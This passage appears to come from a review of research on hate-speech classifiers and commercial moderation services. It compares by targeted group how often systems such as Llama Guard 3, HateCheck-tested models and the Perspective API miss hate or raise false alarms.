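At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches the slur and misses the insinuation. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch the insinuation, but it would also flag every harmless post that mentions women, because the classifier can't distinguish those posts from the insinuation.

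BERT and its successors also take word order and context into account, so they could learn the difference. But if most hateful training posts contain a slur or the name of a group, a model can reproduce the labels quite well by relying on those words, and training does little to make it learn anything subtler. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) found that only 26% and 30% of examples in two widely used Twitter datasets were implicit. The earlier test in which Excell and Al Moubayed deleted offensive words from BERT's training comments also suggests that models can rely too much on such words.

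Sap and colleagues created the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of 44,671 posts, to record what offensive posts imply. The posts came from Twitter, Reddit (including forums for offensive jokes), and extremist sites such as Stormfront. For each post, three crowd workers judged whether it was offensive, whether it was meant to offend and whether it referred to a group. If it did, they named the group and wrote out the stereotype in their own words. The workers named 1,414 groups, most often defined by gender or sexuality, race, or culture and origin. A GPT-2 model that the researchers trained on the corpus still missed 30% of the offensive posts in the test set. The corpus also depends on what its annotators noticed, and 82% of them were white and 4% Black.

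Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a finding that over 93% of the social media posts mentioning Jewish people in this corpus are toxic. A model trained on these posts can therefore learn to treat the word "Jewish" itself as a sign of toxicity. It will then flag harmless posts about Jews without getting any better at recognising antisemitic insinuations that don't name them.

ToxiGen addresses both problems with machine-written text. It has 274,186 statements, about half toxic and half harmless, about 13 groups: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican and Middle Eastern people, LGBTQ people, women, people with mental disabilities, and people with physical disabilities. For each group, the researchers collected 20 to 50 toxic sentences from hate forums and Reddit, and 20 to 50 harmless ones from news articles and blogs. They prompted GPT-3 with samples of these to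 write similar sentences. For about 14,000 statements, they also used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3 towards sentences that the classifier would get wrong. Only 1.8% of the statements contain slurs or profanity.

Training on ToxiGen improved two existing classifiers on every test set. The table shows their AUCs.

| Test set | HateBERT, before | HateBERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
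|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit hate on Twitter | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| *Learning from the Worst* | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The gains on human-written posts are useful but much smaller than those on ToxiGen, so the classifiers probably learned some patterns in GPT-3's writing as well as implicit hate. The table also combines all the groups, so it doesn't show whether the least protected groups gained most.

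ToxiGen's labels are a weak basis for measuring missed hate. Except in a small test set that people checked, a statement is labeled toxic if it was generated by prompting GPT-3 with toxic examples. Annotators who reviewed a sample agreed with that label for 67.7% of the ordinary statements labeled toxic and 40.3% of those written to mislead a classifier. A classifier that agreed perfectly with the annotators would therefore appear to miss about a third of the ordinary statements labeled toxic.

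### Llama Guard 3 on the HateBench data

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also used generated text, but people labelled all of it. The team asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups, both normally and with instructions designed to get around the models' safety training. Three team members, who specialise in hate speech, labelled the answers and agreed closely (alpha = 0.846). Removing refusals left 7,838 texts, 3,641 of them hateful. Because the requests were the same for every group, the texts are easier to compare across groups than posts from different forums.

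Zhang and colleagues ran these texts through Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. It missed 19.4% of the hateful texts overall.

| Targeted category | Missed hate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 14.9% | 94.7% |
| Origin, including immigrants and refugees | 17.3% | 93.4% |
| Disability | 18.8% | 89.4% |
| Race | 20.5% | 87.7% |
| Gender | 22.7% | 92.4% |
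| Sexuality | 27.0% | 84.4% |

Llama Guard's sensitivity was 85.1% for religion and 73.0% for sexuality, so it missed nearly twice as large a share of the hate about sexuality. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the categories are large. A stricter threshold for sexuality is also unlikely to explain it, because that would normally mean fewer false alarms and so higher precision, but precision was also lowest for sexuality.

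The sexuality category covers straight people as well as gay, lesbian and bisexual people, so Llama Guard's result for it doesn't show that the model protects gay people badly. Straight people had the lowest F1 of all 34 groups, at 63.5. Men were also among the lowest, at 73.8, and Christians had the highest, at 92.8, so majority or dominant groups were at both ends of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues don't give miss rates for single groups. But if the four sexuality groups had equal numbers of hateful texts and Llama Guard missed half of those about straight people, it would have missed about 19% of the hate against the other three, which is no worse than its overall rate.

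Llama Guard may do badly on hate against straight people because its training data contained few examples of it, or because the people who labelled that data didn't consider it hateful. Yoder and colleagues note that existing datasets contain little hate against dominant groups, and that annotators of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus rated it as less severe. Llama Guard's result shows that classifiers don't always miss more hate against minorities.

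### Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 on ten groups

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, compared four sizes of Gemma 3 and four of Qwen 3, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 30 versions of the prompt and recorded the probability it assigned to the "hate" label, which gives a score as well as a yes-or-no classification. The table shows the average AUC of all eight models, then the results of the largest model in each family at a threshold of 0.5.

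| Targeted group | Average AUC | Missed by Gemma 3 27B | Missed by Qwen 3 32B | Precision, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ people | 0.69 | 4% | 7% | 59% |
| Christians | 0.67 | 40% | 43% | 71% |
| Latino people | 0.65 | 17% | 23% | 64% |
| Men | 0.65 | 32% | 32% | 64% |
| Jews | 0.64 | 15% | 26% | 61% |
| Asian people | 0.63 | 27% | 29% | 63% |
| White people | 0.59 | 31% | 34% | 57% |
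| Muslims | 0.59 | 31% | 36% | 58% |
| Black people | 0.58 | 20% | 22% | 56% |
| Women | 0.57 | 41% | 36% | 56% |

Debevc and colleagues ranked the groups by AUC and found detection strongest for LGBTQ people and weakest for women and Black people. Every model had its lowest AUC on one of those two groups. The groups rank differently by miss rate. The two large models missed a smaller share of hate against Black people than against most other groups, while hate against Christians, who had the second-highest average AUC, was among the most often missed. Women were the only group with both a low AUC and a high miss rate.

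Gemma 3 27B ranked posts about LGBTQ people and posts about Christians almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but it missed 4% of the hate against LGBTQ people and 40% of the hate against Christians. It evidently gave higher scores to posts about LGBTQ people, whether or not they were hateful. If half of the test posts about each group were hateful, it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the harmless posts about LGBTQ people and a quarter of those about Christians. A moderator could change the balance between missed hate and wrongly flagged posts by using a separate threshold for each group.

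The order also contradicts the Llama Guard results, which were best for Christians and worst for sexuality. The two studies used different models and different texts, so it's impossible to tell which difference explains the reversal. Debevc and colleagues describe their test as evidence that results vary by target, not as a complete fairness audit.

### An impossible count in the HateBench rerun

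Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the HateBench study and extended it to newer language models. They broadly confirmed the original findings, except that nearly every classifier now seemed to do very badly on texts about gay people, mainly because of false alarms. The Perspective API, for example, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones.

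These numbers can't be right. They add up to 595 texts, but the original HateBench design allows at most 324 texts about gay people, including refusals, and the new dataset has 314. Becker and colleagues blamed the thresholds they had chosen, because the problem disappeared when they ran the same analysis on the original study's results. But a different threshold can only turn correct decisions into false alarms or the reverse, without adding texts, so a mistake in assigning texts to groups is more likely.

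Some of the false alarms may still be genuine classifier errors. Becker and colleagues quote a text praising gay people that classifiers had flagged, and models that associate the word "gay" with insults could easily make that mistake. But the figure of 508 shouldn't count as evidence of how often this happens.

### When a gap does not come from the group

Even when errors are counted correctly, a weakness on implicit hate can look like a weakness on one group. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of explicit hate and 60% of implicit hate, whichever group a post attacks. If 20% of the hate against group A is implicit, the classifier misses 16% of it. If 60% of the hate against group B is implicit, it misses 38%. Group B does get less protection, but more training posts about that group won't help much unless those posts contain implicit hate.

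The source of the posts can have a similar effect. The Social Bias Inference Corpus took 4,308 posts from forums that Reddit had banned, two of them for inciting violence against women, and 4,016 from Stormfront, a white-supremacist site. A classifier that handles one forum's style well will seem better at detecting hate against the groups that forum's users attack. Generated text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because language models also differ in style. In the rerun by Becker and colleagues, TweetHate, one of the best classifiers, had an F1 of 0.91 on texts by GPT-3.5, 0.75 on those by GPT-4 and 0.58 on those by OPT, an older model from Meta. If one model refused more often to write about a particular group, that group's set of texts would be easier or harder to classify.

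Labels can also be less reliable for some groups. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label their new texts and checked the model against the human labels in the original HateBench data. The model's F1 was 0.959 for texts about Christians but only 0.754 for texts about Asian people and 0.761 for texts about Black people. Its most common mistake was labeling harmless texts as hateful.

Wrongly labeling harmless texts as hateful can create a false gap in miss rates between groups. Suppose there are 100 hateful and 100 harmless texts about each of two groups, and a classifier catches 90 of the hateful texts about each. The labels for group A are correct, so its measured miss rate is 10%. For group B, 15 harmless texts are wrongly labeled hateful, and the classifier flags only one of them. It now appears to have caught 91 of 115 hateful texts, a miss rate of 21%, although its true miss rate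 for group B is also 10%.

Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing implicit posts only with other implicit posts, or by comparing posts from the same forum, and by having people check the labels for each group. Few datasets have enough posts about smaller groups for that. HateCheck and similar tests instead use the same sentence each time and change only the group it names.

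## Tests that change only the group named in a sentence

Researchers compare how a classifier treats different groups by taking one sentence, such as "I hate immigrants", and making copies that name Muslims, women or gay people instead. If the classifier flags some copies and misses others, the identity term (the word that names the group) must have caused the difference. Researchers call the sentence with a gap for that word a template.

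Templates also give every group the same number of test sentences, which is hard to do with social media posts. But a template has to make sense for every group, so these tests leave out abuse specific to one group, such as antisemitic remarks about ovens. The same wording can also mean different things when applied to different groups, so the test sentences may not be equivalent attacks.

### False alarms on "I am a gay man"

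In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw used templates to study false alarms. They reported that early toxicity classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave very high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so the classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

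Dixon and colleagues measured the problem by putting about 50 identity terms into toxic templates, such as "I hate all X", and harmless ones, such as "I am a X person, ask me anything". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing passages that contained the terms most over-represented in toxic comments. Toxic comments tend to be short, so they balanced the data separately for texts of different lengths. For comparison, they trained another set of models with 4,620 random passages.

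They scored each kind of model by how far the false positive rate for each term was from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on all the template sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate on those containing term t. The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the chosen passages and rose to 77.72 with the random ones, so more data alone didn't cause the improvement. No difference can exceed 1, so sums this large can't come from 50 terms in one model and probably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average difference fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11. The AUC on ordinary comments barely changed (0.960 before and 0.959 after).

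A repair like this could make a classifier miss more abuse. Suppose a word-based classifier has a constant of −2, a weight of 1.5 for "hate" and a weight of 2.5 for "gay". It gives "I am a gay man" a score of σ(0.5) = 0.62 and "I hate all gay people" a score of σ(2) = 0.88, so it flags both at a threshold of 0.5. If training on new harmless examples reduces the weight of "gay" to 0, the scores fall to 0.12 and 0.38, and the classifier flags neither sentence.

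Dixon and colleagues checked for this by calculating the same sum for false negatives. It fell from 36.73 to 30.73, so the miss rates became more even across terms, but the sum doesn't show whether the classifier missed more abuse of gay people than before. Later classifiers still made mistakes such as flagging praise of gay people, which Becker and colleagues found in 2026.

### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied templates to hate speech and to many more kinds of sentence. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people who work on online hate at British, German and American non-profit organisations. From this they listed 59 things that a classifier should be able to do, which they call functionalities, and kept 29. For 18 of these, the classifier must recognise a kind of hate speech, such as threats, slurs, implicit insults or misspelled abuse.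 For the other 11, it must recognise harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as "No X deserves to die" or a quotation that the writer condemns. They left out content that people disagreed about whether to call hateful, such as jokes, which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier.

The test covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Röttger and colleagues generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. Five trained annotators checked each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers removed the 22 cases with less agreement, along with every other case from the same templates, so that no group would lose more cases than another. This left 3,728 cases, of which 2,563 are hateful.

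They tested two BERT classifiers, one trained on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000, and two commercial services, the Perspective API (using its "identity attack" score) and SiftNinja.

| | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, all hateful cases | 24.5% | 34.5% | 10.5% | 91.0% |
| Missed, implicit insults | 28.6% | 38.6% | 15.0% | 100% |
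| Missed, hateful slurs | 39.6% | 59.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% |
| False alarms, all harmless cases | 64.0% | 51.5% | 51.8% | 13.4% |
| False alarms, negated hate ("No X deserves to die") | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| False alarms, quotations that condemn hate | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |

Every classifier except SiftNinja flagged most sentences that negated or condemned hate, so these classifiers evidently relied more on hostile words than on meaning. To compare the seven groups, Röttger and colleagues used the 421 templates that exist for all of them. The next table shows the share of sentences from these templates that each classifier got right.

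| Group named | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

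The first BERT classifier made about twice as many mistakes on sentences about women as on the same sentences about any other group. Of the 421 templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. The classifier got 274 sentences about women wrong, and at most 96 of those could be false alarms, so it missed at least 178 of the 325 hateful ones, or 55%. It made at most 130 mistakes for any other group, so it missed at most 40% of the hateful sentences about each. By the same calculation, the second BERT classifier missed at least 52% of the hateful sentences about disabled people.

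The two BERT classifiers share an architecture, so their different weaknesses probably come from their training data. Both datasets separate hateful tweets from merely offensive or abusive ones, and Röttger and colleagues counted the offensive and abusive tweets as non-hateful. If annotators tended to call sexist tweets offensive rather than hateful, the classifiers would have learned to label such tweets non-hateful.

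The commercial services treated the groups almost equally, but SiftNinja did so because it missed nearly all the hate speech. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good HateCheck result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness, not that it would work well on real posts.

### HateCheck in other languages

Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) had native speakers adapt the test to ten languages for *Multilingual HateCheck*, which has 36,582 cases. They tested a multilingual neural network trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. When they compared its macro F1 by group in three languages, the score was lowest for gay people in French, disabled people in Italian and Black people in Mandarin. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful cases and the F1 for harmless ones, so a low score can reflect false alarms as well as misses.

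Women and immigrants had the two highest scores in all three languages, probably because the Spanish tweets came from HatEval, whose guidelines cover only hate against these two groups. If so, how well a classifier detects hate against women depends heavily on whether its training data include such hate.

The gaps between languages can be much larger than those between groups. In *SGHateCheck*, Ng, Prakash and colleagues (2024) tested language models in Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. The models' average F1 ranged from 0.39 for older people to 0.53 for Muslims. But the models missed 94% of the hateful sentences in Tamil, compared with 36% in Mandarin. Their additional training had included no Tamil hate-speech data.

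How often a classifier misses hate speech also depends on how people write the language. Das, Saha and colleagues (2022) created *HateCheckHIn*, a Hindi test covering ten groups, including Dalits, Muslims, Hindus and Pakistanis. The Perspective API missed 30% of the hateful sentences in ordinary Hindi, but 70% of those that mixed Hindi with English or swapped the scripts, for example by writing Hindi in Latin letters, as people often do online.

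Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini, in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The models generally did better on hate about religion and ethnicity than on hate about gender, sexuality, disability, age or HIV status. On test sentences written by a language model, F1 before further training was 0.70 to 0.78 for religion and ethnicity but often below 0.60 for disability and HIV. But those sentences differed between groups, and only 72% of a sample passed the researchers' quality checks. The template sentences are better evidence and showed a similar pattern.

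### Four language models on the 421 shared templates

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models on HateCheck: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their prompt asked whether each text was hateful and requested a brief reason, but did not define hate speech. Overall, all four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 0.95.

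To compare groups, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error on the 421 shared templates, separately for the hateful and the harmless ones:

Δ(g) = (1/n) Σₜ ( e(t, g) − (1/6) Σₕ e(t, h) )

Here n is the number of templates, and e(t, g) is 1 if the model gets template t wrong when the template names group g, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers the other six groups, h. For each template, the formula compares the model's error on group g with its average error on the others.

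In an invented example with four hateful templates, a model makes these decisions:

| Template | Women | Immigrants | Other five groups | Excess error for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | caught | caught | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | missed | missed | caught | 1 − 1/6 = 5/6 |
| 3 | caught | missed | caught | 0 − 1/6 = −1/6 |
| 4 | caught | caught | caught | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.417, so the excess for women is 41.7 percentage points. This equals the miss rate for women (50%) minus the average miss rate for the other six groups (8.3%). The excesses of the seven groups always add up to zero, so a negative value for Muslims, for example, may mean only that the model missed a lot of hate against women.

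The next table gives the real results on the hateful templates, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
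| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Hy4 and DeepSeek missed clearly more hate against women than against other groups when the sentences differed only in the group named. MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy but the smallest gap for women, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how evenly a model detects hate against different groups.

Wang and Song present the gap as a continuation of the weakness that HateCheck found in BERT. It is much smaller than in the first BERT classifier, whose miss rate was at least 17 points higher for women than for other groups. But the ratio between the miss rates is still large. Judging by its figures, Hy4 missed 9 or 10% of the hateful statements about women and an average of 1 or 2% of the same statements about other groups.

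The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because Wang and Song's method treats related sentences as separate evidence. HateCheck includes misspelled versions of some of its own sentences, and when Hy4 missed a sentence, it often missed the misspelled version too. This hardly weakens the result for Hy4, but it makes GLM's small gap less certain.

### The reasons the models gave

When models missed hate against women, the reason they gave was often that the statement was personal. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", which it described as "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but it flagged the same sentence about trans people as hate based on gender identity. On 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught at least one other version. On 22 of these, its reason for the miss was that the statement was personal or did not target a group, while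 its reason for at least one other version referred to the group's protected status. DeepSeek showed the same contrast on 9 of 16 such templates, and GLM on 4 of 6.

Some sentences give good reason to treat groups differently. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a stranger, whereas "that trans person" mentions a trait that the speaker could have left out. A threat to murder "that woman" is therefore weaker evidence of hatred towards a whole group, although HateCheck's annotators accepted it as hate speech. This reasoning doesn't justify Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general. HateCheck records whether each hateful case attacks a group or an individual, so comparing the two kinds would show how much of the gap comes from ambiguous sentences.

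There is also reason to doubt that the models exempt personal attacks. All four misclassified the same 26 HateCheck cases. In 24 of those, they flagged abuse of individuals or of targets outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels non-hateful. Wang and Song acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, and treat the reasons only as stated criteria.

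They also counted the contrasts automatically by searching for phrases. They took "toward a woman" as a sign that the model treated the statement as personal, but had no matching search pattern for "toward a Muslim" or "toward an immigrant". This may exaggerate the contrast between women and other groups, though the contrast is real in some of the examples they quote.

### Adding a definition to the prompt

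Wang and Song then repeated the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, so if the excess for women came only from ambiguity about whether women counted as a protected group, adding the definition should have removed it. Hy4's excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's barely changed.

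They conclude that the definition did not narrow the gap, because neither reduction was statistically significant. But the definition may have helped, since the confidence intervals include reductions of up to 3.7 points for Hy4 and 4.1 points for DeepSeek, nearly all of DeepSeek's gap.

HateCheck's definition of hate speech made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. The definition mentions national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, a statistically significant change. The model missed 13 statements that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that the definition didn't list immigrants. HateCheck's designers had meant national origin to cover them. A company that writes a similar list could unintentionally weaken protection for a group.

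Removing one group from a policy's list of protected groups can make a moderation system miss more hate speech against a group still on the list. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, tested their company's moderation system, which looks up the relevant parts of a written policy and has a language model apply them. They put three new groups into HateCheck's templates: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of human-like animal characters). When the policy protected all three, the system missed 5.9% of the hateful statements about Trump voters. It missed 13.6% when they removed only furries from the policy and 15.0% when they removed only homeless people. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy caused this, but they didn't test it.

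### False alarms when the wording is the same

Most of the differences in false alarms between groups shrank when Wang and Song compared sentences built from the same templates, which differ only in the group named. On the full test, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. Of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people, 8 were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

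With only 96 harmless templates, 3.6 points amounts to three or four sentences, so the test could easily miss a modest difference. But it does show how an uneven set of sentences can make a classifier seem to treat groups unequally. That can't explain the gap in missed hate against women, which appeared on sentences that were identical except for the group named.

MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 statements that quote hate speech to condemn it, whichever group they named. That's still a lot, but the Perspective API flagged 84% of them in 2020.

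### Other models and real posts

All four models in Wang and Song's study came from Chinese developers, and the sentences were in English. Models built elsewhere may behave differently, but Google's Gemma 3 27B may share the weakness. Among the eight models Debevc and colleagues compared, it had the highest F1 for every group except women. This is weak evidence because the posts differed between groups. Wang and Song also used only one basic prompt wording, apart from the added definition, so part of the gap may depend on that wording.

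HateCheck's test cases have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. That could raise their overall accuracy above what it would be on new sentences. It would be less likely to create a gap in accuracy between sentences about women and those about other groups, because the test uses the same templates for every group.

The larger uncertainty is how well the results apply to real posts, which are often longer and depend on a conversation or an image. HateCheck's sentences also name only one group at a time. Röttger and colleagues interviewed a Black woman who said she received abuse that was both "racialised and gendered". A classifier could pass the tests for Black people and for women and still miss that abuse.

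## Audits of commercial moderation services and platforms

Many websites send each comment to a commercial service for scoring instead of building their own moderation software. Röttger and colleagues tested two such services with HateCheck's short sentences in 2020. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five on a much more varied set of texts, using more than five million queries. Large platforms such as Facebook run private software that outsiders can't query, so evidence about what it misses comes mainly from posts that are still online and from leaked documents.

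### Five services and four datasets

Hartmann and colleagues tested five services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API and the Perspective API. They ran their main tests in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them that summer. Two of their four datasets, ToxiGen (which GPT-3 wrote) and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, contain a lot of implicit hate. The hate in the other two, HateXplain and Civil Comments, is more explicit. From ToxiGen and Civil Comments, they kept only texts on which all the human annotators agreed.

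Each service has its own categories. Hartmann and colleagues picked the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. Microsoft's service had categories for sexual, offensive and profane language but none for hate speech, which may explain some of its misses.

The table gives the share of hateful texts that each service missed, followed by the share of harmless texts that it flagged.

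| Service | ToxiGen | Social Bias Inference Corpus | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 75.4% / 1.2% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 20.9% / 3.3% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% / 16.4% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 28.1% / 20.4% |
| OpenAI | about 54% / 5.6% | 53.4% / 9.0% | 8.9% / 41.1% | 25.6% / 17.1% |
| Amazon | 51.9% / 7.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 20.0% / 44.2% | 8.1% / 7.5% |
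| Google | 35.5% / 39.1% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 4.0% / 76.8% | 1.8% / 58.4% |

The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33.2%, which is almost certainly a mistake. Half of the texts were hateful, so a service that missed 33.2% of them and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest would have an accuracy of 80.6%. The reported accuracy is 70.3%, which implies a miss rate of about 54%. The reported F1 score also fits 54%, and the other four services' figures for ToxiGen are consistent.

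Every service missed far more hate speech on ToxiGen than on the two explicit datasets. Google missed the least, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments, a rate few websites could accept.

The Perspective API missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts because it scored them below the threshold. It still ranked hateful texts above harmless ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, second only to OpenAI's 0.87. Its false alarm rate was only 1.2%, so a website could have lowered the threshold and caught many more hateful texts. Jigsaw, which develops the API, offered customers some advice on choosing a threshold, while the other companies offered little or none.

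Some of these results are already out of date. Hartmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-moderation-001, but the service now uses the name omni-moderation-latest. OpenAI can change the model behind that name, as Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 review of the Perspective API.

### Pinned AUC and the worst-served groups

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using pinned AUC, a measure that Dixon and colleagues had introduced. It is the AUC calculated on a mixture of the test posts about one group and an equal number of posts drawn at random from the whole dataset. The random posts give every group a common point of comparison, so pinned AUC, unlike an AUC calculated only on posts about one group, should fall if a classifier scores everything about that group unusually high or low.

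Pinned AUC's weakness is that it averages four different comparisons. In a hypothetical example, half of the posts are hateful, scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the classifier scores every post about one group too low.

| Hateful post from | Harmless post from | Chance that the hateful post scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about the group | Posts about the group | 0.90 |
| Random posts | Random posts | 0.90 |
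| Posts about the group | Random posts | 0.80 |
| Random posts | Posts about the group | 0.96 |

The average is 0.89 for a group whose posts get low scores, compared with 0.90 for a group whose posts get normal scores. The low scores make hateful posts about the group harder to detect but harmless ones easier to recognise, and the two effects nearly cancel out in the average. Yet at a threshold where the classifier misses 20% of other hateful posts, it misses 41% of those about the group. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge the measure's limitations but consider it the most reliable of its kind. That is debatable, since the measures that Borkan and colleagues proposed in 2019 capture the two effects separately.

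The next table shows pinned AUCs averaged across the five services. Hartmann and colleagues reported no group results for the Social Bias Inference Corpus and no results for Latino or disabled people on HateXplain.

| Targeted group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Asian people | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Latino people | 0.83 | – | 0.72 |
| Disabled people | 0.77 | – | 0.73 |
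| Black people | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Jews | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Muslims | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, posts about women received the most accurate moderation in only 5 of the 15 combinations of service and dataset, although the paper says they consistently did. Four of those five were on ToxiGen, which had just 202 texts about women, and OpenAI's service had its lowest ToxiGen result for this group. Women did have the steadiest averages.

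Average scores were lowest for LGBTQ people on ToxiGen and Civil Comments, but highest for them on HateXplain, where the abuse is short and explicit. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's pinned AUC for LGBTQ people was 0.49, no better than chance. This fits the researchers' conclusion that the services do especially badly on implicit hate against LGBTQ people. They also report that abuse against disabled, Asian and Latino people often went undetected, but they don't give miss rates for each group.

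Performance can depend more on the service than on the group targeted. On ToxiGen texts about disabled people, pinned AUC ranged from 0.41 for Google to 0.93 for OpenAI. Of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jews, 200 hateful and 200 harmless, Google flagged 385. Because it flagged nearly everything, it missed at most 15 hateful texts but also flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

### How single words changed the scores

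In the second experiment, Hartmann and colleagues replaced words for minorities with words for majorities, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian". They used 25,738 sentence pairs based on Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 based on HateXplain. Words for LGBTQ people raised the scores of all five services. "Gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, and "LGBTQ+" by 0.05. Words for Latino people usually lowered the scores.

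The lower scores for words about Latino people could help explain why the services often missed hate against them. Swapping words generally had less effect in hateful sentences, where other words had already pushed up the score. The experiment provides little evidence about disabled people, who appeared in none of the templates and in only 31 of the HateXplain pairs.

The third experiment used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words to estimate how much each word contributes to a score. Suppose a service gives "Muslims lie" a score of 0.8. It gives 0.5 if only "Muslims" is visible, 0.6 if only "lie" is visible, and 0.1 if both are hidden. Revealing "Muslims" adds 0.4 when "lie" is hidden and 0.2 when "lie" is visible, so the contribution of "Muslims" is the average, 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.4 for "lie". Together, the two contributions account for the rise from 0.1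 to 0.8.

Hartmann and colleagues applied SHAP to the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" contributed to the services missing hateful texts. Two of the researchers then read a sample of 1,086 misses. They classified 19 to 28% of each service's misses as implicit hate, and another 8 to 15% used an unusual name for the target that the service didn't recognise. They judged 7 to 12% to be harmless, so the true miss rates are probably a little lower than the table shows.

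### Why women come out differently here

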